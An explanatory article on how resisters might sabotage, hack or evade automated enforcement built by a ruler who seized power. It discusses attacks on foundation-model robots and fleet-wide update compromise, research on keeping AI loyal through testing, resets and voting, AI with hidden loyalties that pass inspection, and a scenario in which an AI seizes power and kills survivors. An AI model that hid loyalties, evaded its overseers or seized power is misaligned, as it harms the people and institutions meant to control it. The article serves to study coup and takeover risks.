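# Sabotage, hacking and insurgency against automated enforcement systems

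## What automated enforcement is and how it can be attacked

An automated enforcement system is a set of sensors, software and machines that detect disobedience, decide on a response and carry it out with little or no human labour. In the most ambitious version, a ruler (human or AI) who had taken control of a country would use cameras, drones, robots and software instead of soldiers and police to keep control. Nobody has built a complete system of this kind, but police forces have built parts of one, and some writers on AI risk now ask what would happen if a government built the rest.

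Resisters are the people or AI systems that still oppose the ruler after it has taken control. They might be citizens dodging a curfew, an underground organisation, soldiers replaced by machines, technicians who maintain those machines, or AI systems that refuse to serve. They differ mainly in what they can access. A passer-by can reach a camera or the body of a robot, while a technician can reach the software inside it. An AI system on the ruler's network might be able to access much more, and faster than any person could.

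Automated enforcement matters because it could let rulers do without the people they have always needed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even a dictator depends on soldiers for force, officials for government and workers for the economy, and that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has checked power throughout history. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where soldiers seized power, met discontent in many parts of society and eventually handed government back because the country could not function well without other people's cooperation. Machines with singular loyalty, meaning they are openly built to obey one person or small group, could let a ruler stay in power despite such discontent.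 Davidson suggested that if protesters came, the ruler could have drones send them home, an order that soldiers might have refused.

Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 once production grows. Human members of a security force can defect, which means refusing to carry out orders and includes desertion, deliberate inaction and changing sides. If machines never defect, and are that cheap to run and also cheap to guard, seized power may be cheap to hold, possibly for a very long time. But somebody has to maintain the machines and stop other people from interfering with them, and it is far from obvious that this is easier than keeping an army loyal.

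### One act of enforcement

In a city under curfew, a patrol robot might take its directions from a network of street cameras. When a woman crosses a square at midnight, a camera records her (sensing). Software detects a person in the image, compares her face with a database and finds that she has no permit to be out (identification). A second program applies the ruler's policy and chooses a response, in this case sending the robot. A radio link carries the order and her position, which is updated as she walks. The robot drives to the square and blocks her way. The whole system depends on supply and repair, including electricity, a charging dock, spare parts, software updates, and people or machines to fix what breaks.

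Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, write out a similar sequence for a single robot that runs on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model of the kind behind chatbots. In words, it goes like this:

(task, memory, observation) → picture of the world → reasoning → plan → action command → state of the robot → state of the surroundings

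The system then observes the changed surroundings and repeats the sequence, so errors can build up. A robot that slightly misjudges the woman's position may turn the wrong way, get a worse view of her and make a larger error next time.

### Where the attacks come in

Most attacks that resisters could try take one of six forms. Each tends to start at a particular point in the chain, although its effects may appear elsewhere.

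| Form of attack | Where it usually enters | What happens in the curfew example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | Sensing, physical action, supply | Someone wrecks the camera over the square, or the robot |
| Cyber intrusion | Decision, communication | An intruder gets into the program that dispatches robots |
| Deceived sensors | Sensing | The robot's positioning receiver accepts a false location |
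| Adversarial input | Identification, decision | The camera delivers a clear picture of the woman and the software finds nobody in it |
| Corrupted training or updates | Supply | Every robot loads an update with a hidden fault |
| Disloyal insider | Any link | A clerk quietly adds the woman to the permit list |

Sensor spoofing and adversarial inputs are easy to confuse. Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal, so the data are wrong from the start. An adversarial input is designed to make an AI system err, and the sensor may be working perfectly. Liu and colleagues distinguish attacks by which boundary the attacker crossed first. They describe an attack with four elements, ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩: the first compromised boundary, the mechanism, the path along which the attack spreads, and the final effect. If a robot's vision system correctly reads misleading text in its surroundings and the model wrongly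 treats it as a command, the attack entered through the environment. If the attacker interferes with the raw light or sound, it entered through the sensor. The robot may do the same wrong thing in both cases, but a better sensor would help only in the second.

Corrupted updates work because machines trust them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots that run on foundation models, defines a supply-chain compromise as one that brings in tampered components through outside distribution, update or integration channels, which the robots then trust and load. It also warns that one compromised robot or one falsified message can spread failures across a fleet. Damage to a single street camera doesn't spread this way unless other machines depend on that camera. A flaw shared by every copy of a design would also widen the reach of many of the other attacks.

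Unlike the other entries in the table, the insider is a kind of attacker, not a kind of attack. An engineer could corrupt an update, a dispatcher could misdirect a patrol, and a guard could leave a depot door open. Forethought adds that the insider could be an AI system instead of a human. The system might have a secret loyalty to someone other than its apparent master and pass every inspection until that person called on it.

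Making machines more capable can lengthen this list as well as shorten it. A conventional robot accepts structured commands and a fixed set of sensor readings. One built on a foundation model may also act on spoken instructions, written signs, stored memories and messages from other machines. Liu and colleagues point out that false information may then be enough for an attack, without access to the motors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), which sorts threats by perception, cognition, planning, action and the wider agentic system, states that "deeper capability entails broader risk". Greater capability may also help a machine notice that something is wrong, so the net effect is uncertain.

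Research covers the chain unevenly. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to August 2026. Most of the attack studies concern perception and the interfaces that turn plans into actions, and far fewer examine networking, long-term memory or trust between robots. Liu and colleagues note that these counts measure what researchers study, not how often attacks happen or succeed. Still, a ruler's apparatus would rely heavily on networks and on trust between machines, which are among the less studied parts.

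### Evade, degrade, disable, capture

Resisters can evade, degrade, disable or capture an automated enforcement system. Someone *evades* it if they cross the square once during curfew and no robot stops them. The system still works as well as before, so the next person runs the same risk. Resisters *degrade* it if it works worse afterwards, for example because the cameras miss one walker in three or raise so many false alarms that the robot spends the night driving to empty streets. They *disable* it if it stops working, so that the robot sits in its dock and nothing enforces the curfew. They *capture* it if they turn it to their own use, for example by making the robot take their orders or by using the working cameras to see where the patrols are.

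Computer security uses related terms. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, which the OECD's summary lists as violations of availability, integrity or privacy. Vassilev's slides on the subject describe an availability breakdown as disruption of timely and reliable access to a model, and an integrity violation as causing incorrect output. A disabled patrol is a loss of availability. Each evasion by adversarial input violates integrity, and many such violations add up to a degraded system. None of the four degrees corresponds to a privacy violation, but resisters who learned whose faces were in the database would know who could walk about freely.

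How long an attack lasts and how far it reaches matter as much to the ruler as its degree. A wrecked camera stops enforcement at one corner until a crew repairs it, while a bad update might stop enforcement across a city. Attacks of different degrees can also be combined. Forethought describes a hacker who disables some military machines and seizes others. Davidson made a related point in the interview, that a secretly loyal tenth of a force could be enough for a coup if the other nine tenths default to inaction in a crisis. Both examples concern coup plotters, and Forethought's hacker has far better tools than anyone else, which resisters usually would not. But for resisters too, a few captured robots would be much more useful if the rest had stopped.

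### How much is automatic today

Automation has gone furthest in sensing and identification. Between October 2025 and March 2026, London's Metropolitan Police ran facial-recognition cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures in Croydon, south London. According to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, more than 470,000 people walked past, the system raised one false alert, and officers made 173 arrests. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras ran for only about 100 hours in six months. The force switches them on only when officers are nearby. Staff watch the feeds from elsewhere, and the officers in the street stop the person, check the match and make the arrest.

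The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests in total across London, and 12 false alerts from over three million faces in one year. That is an impressively low rate of false alerts, but the figures don't include wanted people whom the cameras missed, which anyone interested in evasion would need to know. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out plans for a law specific to the technology and a watchdog, after an £11 million investment to triple the number of camera vans. In it, Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, supports using the technology with "a real police officer making the final decision".

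Police drones in the United States can automate the journey to the scene. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a brief for American police forces, describes drones kept at fixed sites that fly to the location of an emergency call and stream video to officers. In most programmes, people monitor the calls and decide whether to launch, and a pilot usually flies the drone. Some launches are automatic. Police in Miami Beach are testing a feature that launches a drone and flies it, without manual control, to the position broadcast by an officer's body camera. Drones return to base to recharge, and staff often check that they are fit to fly again.

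The legal obstacles to more automation are falling quickly. The digital-rights group EFF found that by February 2026 more than 1,000 American public safety agencies held the federal waivers needed to automate such flights, which let one operator run several drones. The FAA's *Drone Debrief* reports more than 950 waivers in the eight months after the agency simplified applications in April 2025. Some waiver holders have yet to start a programme.

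Ground robots lag behind. The technology firm SUPCON has put 15 of them on traffic duty in the Chinese city of Hangzhou since May 2026. They move between set positions on their own from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., while police teams monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. They spot and warn riders without helmets and pedestrians who cross against the lights, but they are unarmed and cannot make arrests. Enforcement stays with human officers, as Popa (2026) notes in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the company's count of 170,000 warnings, which Reuters could not verify, and reports that strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the robots' cameras and radar.

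The robot in Zhang's *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, comes closer to the one in the curfew example. This humanoid can patrol preset routes, and its maker says it turns fixed surveillance points into mobile patrols. There is less evidence from elsewhere. iProfesional's *Evalúan el uso de robots cuadrúpedos y humanoides en la policía* (2026) reports that a police centre tested two Chinese robots and found their patrol functions unready for public streets because they still relied on basic routines and factory-set movements. In the United States, the news outlet Proof News counted at least 21 security robot systems over the past decade, according to Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026). Singapore wants humanoids to help with dangerous police work and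 prison duties by 2028, according to CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026).

Machines now watch, match faces, issue warnings and sometimes fly themselves to a scene, but people still make the arrests and do much of the deciding and maintenance. The very different system in Forethought's scenarios needs robots that can fully replace a soldier and AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking. We can learn a fair amount from Croydon or Hangzhou about the early stages of enforcement in such a system, but very little about the final ones.

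### What to compare with what

To find out whether machines would be harder to undermine than people, we can compare a curfew enforced by soldiers and police with one enforced by machines. The ruler, aims, budget and population should be the same in both cases, and the resisters should be equally determined and have the same tools. It is easy to bias this comparison by accident, because machines look feeble if a traffic robot of 2026 is compared with a trained soldier, and invincible if a flawless future robot is compared with an unpaid conscript.

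The four degrees also apply to human forces. The woman can slip past a sentry, bribes and deliberate slowness degrade a police force, a mutiny disables a regiment, and resisters capture a regiment when it changes sides. Defection can work at every degree, from guards ignoring a violation to an army joining the resisters. Resisters facing machines that cannot defect would have to get the same results by hacking, deception, sabotage or cutting off supplies, or by winning over the people who still run the machines.

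Real forces will mix humans and machines. Soldiers already rely on radios and cameras, and a robot force may keep human technicians for a long time. Rulers also depend on workers, which is separate from their dependence on enforcers. Ghana's coup leaders gave way because they needed the rest of society to cooperate, and a ruler whose farms, hospitals and power stations still run on human labour remains exposed to strikes, however many patrol robots it owns. In Forethought's worst case, machines replace the workers as well as the soldiers. Replacing the workers would strengthen a ruler enormously, but that strength would come from automating the economy rather than enforcement. A fair test of automated enforcement therefore compares two rulers with the same economy and changes only who does the policing.

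## The case that machines are harder to undermine than soldiers and police

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in a 2026 essay that Magee quotes that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because rulers depend on people who may refuse orders. According to The Decoder, Amodei's main concern about autonomous weapons is that too few people could have their "fingers on the button".

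People who think machines would be harder to undermine than soldiers and police have to show that a ruler could do without human supporters and that the machines would stay under the ruler's control.

### A force with nobody to win over

A coup can succeed with very few soldiers if the rest of the armed forces stay out of it. Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups mentions the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Coup attempts are rare in established democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. A general who wants to seize power must therefore find out who would join, and asking the wrong person could end the plot.

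Singular loyalty would make this search unnecessary. Forethought adds that after a takeover, the ruler could use AI systems to replace strikers and even the allies who helped carry it out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies can rely on a much smaller coalition, and that permanent loyalty is significantly easier to secure from AI than from people.

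Human refusal still matters. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* credits them with probably preventing a greater catastrophe. Officials can also carry out an order so slowly that it has no effect. Even a willing bureaucracy is slow and inefficient, which limits how far a leader can intrude on people's lives. Automation could remove all these limits.

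But a ruler wouldn't get obedient machines by default. Forethought expects pressure to make military AI follow the law and ethical norms, not only its leader. It worries that this pressure may fail, partly because a head of state often commands the armed forces and so has a legitimate reason to demand obedience. Developers might also train a system to follow both the law and the president without deciding which comes first, or the military might rush robots into service during a war before anyone had checked them.

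Some developers are trying to build machines that would refuse to help with an illegitimate power grab. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, says Claude should think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such power grabs have traditionally required. Claude should refuse to help just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If robots trained this way policed a city, the ruler would still risk having orders refused on grounds of conscience, although a ruler who controlled the training could try to remove this behavior.

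Forethought thinks militaries are more likely to deploy AI whose training never covered coups than AI trained specifically to take part in them. Such a system might obey or refuse an illegal order, and nobody may know which in advance. Early in an automated regime, the ruler could therefore be about as unsure of the robots' obedience as a general plotting a coup is of the officers' obedience.

### How loyal machines could stay loyal

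In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) examine how long obedient machines could stay that way if a ruler does get them. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could then build institutions that would pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years. A ruler who wants to hold a country for thirty years needs much less than that, so the methods they describe could matter a great deal even if the longer claim is wrong.

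Finnveden and colleagues begin with the reasons governments have fallen. Foreigners invade, leaders age and die, new technologies favour new values, and people inside the state rebel. Ageing may matter less than it seems. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. They divide rebellions, the important category for resisters, into two kinds. In the first, the regime's essential supporters, such as the army, launch a coup or let one proceed. In the second, rebels win even though those supporters oppose them throughout. Replacing the supporters with loyal AI would eliminate the first kind, but rebels who could win without the supporters' help would remain a danger unless the regime was far stronger than its population.

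**Storing the goal.** A machine can keep pursuing a goal only if its stored record of that goal survives. Digital error correction protects the record by keeping several copies of each piece of data and using the majority value. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a single copy fails one time in 100, a majority of three fails about three times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Computation can be protected the same way, by having several pieces of hardware perform each step and using the most common answer. For a computation of *w* steps, the amount of work then grows roughly in proportion to *w* log *w* instead of *w*, which is practical even for enormous computations.

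An earthquake could destroy every copy in a building at once, so the institution would also keep copies at distant sites and replace any it lost. Finnveden and colleagues extend this from data to the AI systems and the resources needed to rebuild. An attacker would then have to destroy nearly everything at the same time, since whatever survived could be used to restore the rest.

A perfectly stored goal is useless if the machines pursue a different one. Getting AI to pursue the intended goal is known as the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues call a system aligned if it is competent at pursuing the goal and its failures are accidents. An aligned police robot might drive into a canal by mistake, but it could not defect, because it would never choose an action in order to harm the ruler.

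They think a stable regime could get by with solving an easier version of this problem than the one AI researchers usually worry about. It would only have to control human-level AI rather than a superintelligence, and the AI's values would only need to be close to the ruler's. A regime without serious rivals could also use slow, expensive methods, such as studying one system's reasoning at length before trusting it, because it could stop anyone else from running faster and less careful AI.

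**Testing, resetting and outvoting.** Machines that learn might change their goals as they learn. Finnveden and colleagues propose several defences, all of which depend on being able to copy a digital mind:

- The institution simulates situations that an AI might face, including crises in which it plays a pivotal role, and sees what it does.
- It often resets AI systems to a version that it has already tested. A patrol robot might start every shift with the same mind, so that nothing it saw on yesterday's shift could turn it against the ruler.
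- Some jobs need long experience. For these, less experienced copies supervise the experienced one and block anything that looks catastrophic.
- Many copies with slightly different backgrounds judge an important decision separately, and the majority wins.

Developers can put an automated system through thousands of convincing simulated mutinies, erase its memory after each one and deploy the version that always obeyed. An army can't test its officers this way because it can't erase their memories or choose between versions of the same person.

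Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the tests. A disloyal system could behave well until it received an input that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a particular huge number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. They suggest supervising a system closely whenever it meets an unfamiliar kind of input, and using tools that read its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that a regime willing to make large sacrifices for AI that can be read this way could eventually get it.

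Voting among copies removes only drift that is effectively random, just as storing five copies protects only against random damage. If one argument or experience pushes every copy the same way, the majority will be wrong too. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest giving fresh copies the same evidence in different orders and comparing their answers. If that fails, a cautious institution could keep its AI away from the troublesome idea, or even halt philosophical progress. Such limits seem absurdly restrictive for most societies, but a dictator might gladly accept them.

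Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) illustrates the result with a Stalin who could copy himself in the 1950s and who staffed the Politburo, the police and the army entirely with copies. By Finnveden and colleagues' reasoning, these copies could end up fighting each other, because each copy of a human mind might pursue its own happiness. They expect purpose-built AI to give its designer more control.

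### Watching everyone else

Loyal machines could still lose to a stronger opponent. Finnveden and colleagues therefore assume a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic power, can make any number of reliably loyal AI systems, and is determined to stay in charge. Such an institution would not need the public to do anything, so people could no longer hurt it by refusing to work or fight. They would have to act against it, and it could watch for that.

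In the extreme case, one human-level AI would watch each person all day. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting the computing power for one such watcher cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or roughly $88,000 a year, which no government could afford for a whole population. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Another decade at those rates would cut the annual cost per person to between $300 and $15,000, not counting cameras and other equipment. AGI might also make society much richer, and Finnveden and colleagues conclude that even constant individual surveillance would take up only a small fraction of what the economy could produce.

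They doubt that a regime would need to go so far. With copies of everything important spread around the world, it could ignore most hostile acts and concentrate on the few that might threaten it as a whole, such as building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. Other AI systems would be harder to watch than people, because a loyal AI may not understand what a much more capable one is doing. The regime might therefore have to keep the best AI for itself and ban anything better.

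Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about hostile attacks is cybersecurity. They say a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to hacks that could do damage everywhere, and that a more decentralised world would survive such hacks. This is quite a large concession if their argument is applied to police robots, because hacking would be one of the main options left to resisters who could no longer win over the police.

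### What the argument takes for granted

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such stability is feasible but say little about how likely it is. They also don't claim it would be possible as soon as AGI arrived. They are most confident about preserving information and about a dominant institution's ability to suppress threats. They are less sure that AI can be given the right goals and keep them, because they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. The conclusion that machines would be harder to undermine than people depends on these three premises, which may all fail for a new or contested regime.

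The case assumes that the alignment problem has been solved. In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues wrote that nobody had solved it, and that humanity knew less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling humans. The problem remains unsolved. A ruler who took power before it was solved would have machines that usually obeyed, but no good reason to expect them to obey in a crisis unlike anything in their training. If alignment fails badly, misaligned AI may end up in charge instead of the ruler, which would not help human resisters.

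**Uncontested dominance.** A ruler with powerful foreign enemies, or with half the army still in opposition, cannot stop others from running better AI and must match them. Keeping up means the ruler can't spend months testing every new robot or erase useful experience each night, so the harder version of the alignment problem returns. Surveillance also becomes less effective, because enemies abroad can shelter resisters and supply them with tools. Forethought notes that a single country could still use AGI to lock in its own system at home. But that system would last indefinitely only if the country came to dominate the world or could keep a stable share of global power.

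Distant backup sites, tested AI and automated repair all take time to build, so a ruler who has just seized power would still rely on the people and machines already there. But the regime would only need to stay secure long enough to strengthen its position. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years uses them to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty. Finnveden and colleagues also expect that a regime could add stability gradually. If they are right, resisters would have their best chance in the first few years, and waiting for the regime to weaken with age, as people have often done under dictators, could be a serious mistake.

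### A thousand officers, then a thousand robots

Suppose 50,000 people fill the square in front of a ruler's palace, and the ruler orders its forces to clear the square by shooting. In one case the forces are 1,000 police officers, and in the other they are 1,000 robots with singular loyalty. Everything else is the same, including an economy that still needs human workers.

| Route to stopping the force | 1,000 officers | 1,000 robots |
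|---|---|---|
| Refusal to shoot | Some officers may hold their fire and others may follow | Vanishes, unless the builders trained the robots to refuse |
| Deliberate slowness | Units arrive late or "lose" the order | Vanishes among the robots, but remains among any human technicians |
| Appeals, family ties and bribes | The crowd may include officers' friends and relatives | Vanishes among the robots, but remains among the people who run them |
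| Fear and tiredness | Outnumbered officers may retreat, and all of them need sleep | Vanishes, although robots must recharge |
| Blocking or damaging the force | Possible, at great risk to both sides | Remains |
| Deception | A false report may send the officers elsewhere | Remains, through deceived sensors or adversarial inputs |
| Cutting supplies or communications | Officers can improvise for a while | Remains, and may work faster |
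| Hacking | Can disrupt radios and records | Remains, and might stop or capture the robots themselves |
| Strikes elsewhere | Put pressure on the ruler | Remain |

The top half of the table shows why the loss of human enforcers worries people so much. The crowd's main advantage over the police was that it could make them unwilling to act, so it didn't have to defeat them. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post on how military technology shapes politics, suggests that mass protest may become easy to ignore while individual hackers and saboteurs can still disrupt large systems. In this example, one technician at the depot might achieve more than 50,000 people with no technical skills.

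Using identical robots would also change the odds that refusals stop an operation. If each of 1,000 officers has an independent 10% chance of refusing to shoot, about 100 will refuse, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. If 1,000 robots instead share a design that has a 10% chance of making them refuse, either all of them will refuse or none will. When 70 refusals are enough to stop the operation, the officers will almost always stop it, while the robots will do so only one time in ten. When it takes 300, the robots are less reliable for the ruler, because that many independent refusals will almost never happen. But real officers watch each other, so 100 refusals could quickly become 300.

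The ruler's great advantage with robots is that it can test them before using them. If it can simulate the square realistically, it may find the 10% problem and fix it, whereas it will learn what its police officers do only when they face the crowd. A ruler in its first month, with robots built for another army and no time to test them, would be taking much the same gamble with either force.

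## The case that machines are easier to undermine

Testing removes only the flaws that testers find, and every robot of the same model shares the ones they miss, so an attack that works on one may work on all of them. Soldiers differ, so a bribe or an argument that wins over one may fail with another. Resisters could also reach networked machines from another country, use a captured robot without having to persuade it of anything, and attack the central command that all the robots rely on.

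### One flaw in every copy

Security experts have argued for more than twenty years about flaws shared by every copy of a design, a problem they call "monoculture", after the farming term. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks at the same time. It cited a 94% share for Windows in the American consumer market.

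Geer and colleagues thought that only two kinds of attack could threaten a whole society. One hits a unique and indispensable computer, such as the one that handles emergency calls. The other is a cascade, in which each infected computer infects others. Cascades spread fastest among identical computers, because a malicious program that works on one will work on the next. Spare computers don't help if they have the same flaw, so Geer and colleagues recommended using different kinds. They proposed that no operating system should run more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

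The Blaster worm of August 2003 used one flaw in Windows to infect more than 1.4 million systems in less than a month, according to *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in Communications of the ACM. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used another Windows flaw to infect more than 300,000 computers within days.

One faulty update can disable millions of machines at once, as an accident in 2024 showed. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update to Falcon Sensor, a program that protects computers from intruders. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed and could not restart properly, which disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. The computers accepted the update because it came from their supplier, as police robots would, so a similar mistake or a deliberate version of it might stop a whole fleet in a morning.

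The outage disabled those computers but didn't give anyone control of them. It also affected well under 1% of the world's Windows computers, because the rest didn't run the faulty program. If a ruler's robots had all run it, they would all have been exposed to the fault.

### Reach, capture and command

Someone who wants to win over a garrison has to approach soldiers one at a time, and any of them might report the conversation. An intruder on a network can try thousands of machines at once from a safe distance. Geer (2005), in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, worked out how quickly the risk grows with size. Let each of *y* computers have a chance *x* of catching an infection from outside, and assume that one infection then spreads to all of them. The chance that the whole organisation goes down is

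1 − (1 − *x*)ʸ

If each of 5,000 computers has an independent chance *x* of being broken into, the chance that at least one is broken into reaches 50% when *x* is only about 1 in 7,200. With 100,000 computers, *x* need only be about 1 in 144,000. A bigger robot force could therefore be easier to break into than a smaller one, which is generally not true of armies. But this result depends on infections spreading freely from one computer to the others, and a careful ruler would put barriers between groups of robots to limit that spread.

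A ruler probably has more to fear from robots being captured than from robots breaking down. Captured robots would obey whoever controlled their software, whereas captured soldiers could refuse to fight for their captors. Forethought warns that a hacker with exclusive access to the best AI could seize a military's deployed robots, although this threat would come more from an ambitious insider or a foreign government than from ordinary resisters. Hackers have broken into real robots and cameras, but on a far smaller scale.

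A ruler also needs some way to give orders to all its robots, and whoever controls that system may control the robots. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Birman and Schneider, 2008), a workshop report for the US Air Force, describes a similar danger in software that lets many servers share the same hardware. An attacker who takes over that software gets every server that runs on it. Data centres and power supplies also concentrate risk physically. Geer and colleagues worried less about such unique targets than about cascades, because defenders know where the targets are and can concentrate on guarding them. The command system would be the most valuable target for resisters, and probably also the best defended.

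### The odds for a hundred robots

If a ruler has 100 robots and each has a 5% chance of failing in a crisis, the ruler will lose five on average, whatever the robots have in common. But the chance of a disaster depends greatly on whether they fail separately or together. The table compares robots that fail independently with robots of one, two or five designs. In the shared-design cases, a flaw in a design stops every robot built to it, and the designs fail independently of each other.

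| | 100 independent robots | One design | Two designs, 50 robots each | Five designs, 20 robots each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that at least one robot fails | 99.4% | 5% | 9.75% | 22.6% |
| Chance that at least half fail | Below 1 in 10³⁶ | 5% | 9.75% | 0.12% |
| Chance that all fail | Below 1 in 10¹³⁰ | 5% | 0.25% | About 1 in 3 million |

With five designs, the ruler loses at least half its robots only if three or more designs fail:

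10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

A ruler whose robots fail independently has constant small problems but essentially no chance of a collapse. Identical robots all work in 19 crises out of 20 and all fail in the other one, which leaves the ruler without police.

In the two-design column, neither design makes up more than half the force, which is the limit that Geer and colleagues proposed. Compared with a single design, this split nearly doubles the chance of losing half the force but makes total loss twenty times less likely. Five designs are much better than one for a ruler who can get by with half the robots. But if a single captured squad could open the palace gates, the ruler should prefer one design, because with five there is a 22.6% chance that at least one fails.

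These figures are for accidental failures, but resisters would look for flaws on purpose. In *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, a post to a security mailing list, Cowan (2003) points out that an intelligent attacker can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one, while the defender also spends about twice as much to run them. Going from one design to five makes an accidental loss of half the force about 43 times less likely, but by Cowan's reasoning it only about triples the work for resisters, who must break three designs. Some attackers already combine flaws. Geer and colleagues mention the Nimda worm, which could spread through any of five separate weaknesses.

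The designs may not be fully independent either. Machines have to share some protocols to communicate, and *Risks of Monoculture* notes that diversity cannot protect against an attack on the protocol. If all five designs used a radio protocol that had its own 1% chance of failing in a crisis, the chance of losing at least half the robots would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

### What uniformity is good for

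Bruce Schneier co-wrote the 2003 warning with six others but later decided it was too simple. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he notes that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion it could have infected. Computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, settings and updates. A police fleet with a single owner would probably vary less than the internet, so his objection is weaker for robots.

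His other objections are harder to dismiss. A team of experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two. Two or three types of system also give little of the protection that a crop gets from hundreds of varieties. And intruders can enter a mixed network through its weakest part. Dave Aucsmith, replying to Geer in *Monoculture* (2003), compares computers to aircraft. Airlines standardise their fleets to make buying and maintaining aircraft cheaper, rather than buying as many types as possible in case a defect grounds one. But a ruler has more reason than an airline to pay for variety, because a grounded airline mostly loses money, while a ruler whose police all stop at once might lose control of the country.

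The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. Experts at a workshop that Birman and Schneider describe thought that most weaknesses came from mistakes in setting up machines, although they had no data to confirm it. Specialists can set up one standard configuration correctly, but they are unlikely to do so for every machine when all of them differ. The experts therefore recommended going ahead with the uniform desktops, but warned that attackers would respond by looking for flaws in the software itself, which uniformity makes more dangerous.

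Its proposed defence was to vary the copies automatically. A program can randomly rearrange the internal layout of each copy without changing what the copy does. An attack designed for one layout will then usually crash a copy that has another, instead of taking control of it. A robot that would have been captured could then be disabled instead. That would greatly reassure a ruler who feared an attack by its own robots, but it would not stop resisters who only wanted the patrols to end. Birman and Schneider note that a crash can be very damaging in combat, and that the defence works only with some probability.

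Identical machines can also help to protect each other. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis propose that copies of the same program watch for attacks and warn the other copies when they detect one. A warning from the first robot attacked might save the rest, unless resisters attacked them all within the same minute. Engineers can also write a single repair that works on every copy, but owners don't always install it. When the Slammer worm struck in 2003, the repair for the flaw it used was already six months old. A ruler could force every robot to update overnight, but would then depend on the kind of update channel that failed in the CrowdStrike outage.

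### Soldiers fail together too

The independent robots in the table are a poor model of an army, because one soldier's refusal encourages others. If no soldier would refuse to fire in nine crises out of ten, but each had an even chance of refusing in the tenth, each would still refuse 5% of the time overall, and a force of 100 would still average five refusals. Yet the chance that at least half refuse would be about 5.4%, slightly higher than the chance that 100 identical robots fail. These numbers are invented, but they show that a human army can be as prone to sudden collapse as a force of identical robots. In the tenth crisis, however, about half the soldiers would still obey, while a flaw shared by all the robots could leave the ruler with no force at all.

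Soldiers' refusals usually have to spread from person to person, which may give commanders time to isolate a wavering unit or bring in troops from another region. Robots with a shared flaw could stop across the whole country within minutes. But engineers might find the flaw and repair every robot by the next day. A mutiny is harder to undo, because the soldiers now know how many of the others will join in. Resisters might get only one chance to use a shared flaw, and they would gain little from it unless they were ready to act while the robots were down.

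A dictator could reduce the danger by buying from several makers. Forethought recommends that governments do this with military AI, so that no small group can use one compromised supplier to stage a coup. Variety would protect a dictator against hackers in much the same way, but the regime would have to train more technicians, stock more kinds of spare parts and get rival products to work together. It would also have to trust several groups of engineers, each of which could build a secret loyalty into its own machines.

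### Would local forces stop a dominant AI?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks variety could protect whole societies. He was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 takes over the world, releases biological weapons in 2030 and has drones kill the survivors. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers in this story while everyone else's defences barely improve.

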